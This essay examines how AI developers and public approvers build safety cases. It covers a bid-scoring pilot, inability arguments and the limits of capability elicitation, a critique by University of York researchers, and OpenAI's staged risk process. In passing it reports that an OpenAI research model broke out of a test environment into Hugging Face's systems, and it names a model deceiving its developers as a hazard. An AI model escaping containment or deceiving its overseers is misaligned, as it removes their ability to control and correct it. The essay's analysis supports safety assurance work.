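The main problem is that the model and the official can agree on the wrong company, for example if both favour long, polished bids. Under the old process, a disagreement between officials starts a discussion that can reveal a mistake. A model that always agreed with the official would remove this safeguard completely, yet its inconsistency would be zero, the best possible result. The pilot may also encourage such agreement. In the trial, the model and the official scored bids independently, but the system is also meant to give the official its assessments and reasons. An official who reads these first may follow them, as many radiologists did with wrong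 suggestions.

The claim also covers far more than consistency. Lee and colleagues define risk along nine dimensions, including security, fairness and privacy, but give figures for only one aspect of reliability.

An approver could learn more from two easy tests than from the rate of agreement. Testers could plant known errors in the bids, such as a missing certificate or a wrong total, and count how many each pair of reviewers catches. They could also submit identical bids under different company names to test for fairness. Both tests have right answers, although neither would reveal the correct score for a whole bid.

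### Arguing that a model cannot do the harm

A general-purpose model may have abilities that its owner never wanted, such as writing malicious software. For harms of this kind, developers can use an inability argument, which Lee and colleagues trace to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024). It claims that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, and in full it needs five premises:

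1. Causing the harm requires certain abilities.
2. Any model with those abilities could complete a particular set of test tasks.
3. The testers brought out the best performance of which the model is capable, a process known as elicitation.
4. The model failed the tasks.
5. Nothing that users might add later, such as better tools or further training, would make up the difference.

An argument that a model is incapable of causing a harm holds under any operating profile, so it can be made without knowing who will use the model or for what. But it doesn't help with harm that comes from the component's normal job, because the abilities the job requires are enough to cause the harm. For example, a component that steers a car could steer it into someone, and one that scores bids could score them unfairly.

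The third premise is the hardest to support, because a model may fail a task that it could have done with a better prompt, more time or another tool. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that developers promise to elicit their models' capabilities well enough not to underestimate them. The conclusion depends heavily on how often that elicitation succeeds, which an approver can't learn from the promise.

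For example, an assessor may think it equally likely that a model has a dangerous ability and that it lacks it. If the testers would bring out an existing ability 80% of the time, a failed test leaves a probability of

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

that the model has the ability. If they would succeed only 30% of the time, the probability is still 41%. Repeating the same attempt a thousand times adds little, since an attempt that fails for lack of a tool will go on failing. Testers can get a better idea of how good their methods are by trying them on a model that is known to have the ability. A wide margin helps as well. A model that fails at tasks far easier than the harmful one is more convincingly incapable than one that fails only at the last step.

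As models improve, developers also become unable to argue that a model is safe because it can't cause serious harm. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, having previously said only that it might. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The developer of such a model must instead argue that safeguards prevent the harm.

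### Safe because nobody found a problem

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that AI developers use the term "safety case" but follow little of the practice behind it. Their main complaint is that most of the published cases and templates they examined concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. Developers who use them in effect call the model safe because they found no problem with it. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the planes don't crash in tests.

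They also find the hazard analysis incomplete. One influential framework considers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which leaves out lesser harms, such as psychological harm from a model that flatters its users. Some of the arguments are also missing steps. In a published inability case, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence is enough.

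Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative for two hazards: a model that deceives its developers, and one that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at release and afterwards. For the weapons hazard, the developer would consider what the training data contain, train the model to refuse harmful requests, add protection where refusals are unreliable, and record who accepts the remaining risk.

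Feakins and colleagues are right about the missing hazards and reasoning. Their point about timing is less decisive, because nobody can calculate how much safer a choice of training data makes a model. Developers still have to test the result, and much of the safety argument will depend on those tests. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many numerical methods from safety engineering to work poorly on such models, and they point out that AI has no established standards from which to derive safety requirements.

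OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, partly answers the criticism. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. That is a fair reason to rely more on tests than an aircraft designer would, since a developer cannot analyse an unexpected ability in advance, but it does little to justify omitting known hazards.

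In November, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* how it manages risk from training to release. In July, one of its research models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The document divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. On paper, this answers much of the complaint about timing.

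OpenAI decides whether its own safety argument is good enough, without an independent approver. An internal advisory group can examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that four outside organisations have also begun to evaluate the company's alignment work (its efforts to make models behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring. These organisations can challenge the evidence, which is valuable.

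The tender office would still have most of its work to do even if OpenAI provided an excellent safety case. OpenAI's case covers dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it does not cover whether the model favours polished bids. The office needs its own argument on that question. It also needs OpenAI to provide advance notice of updates, continued access to the version the office tested, and a list of known weaknesses.
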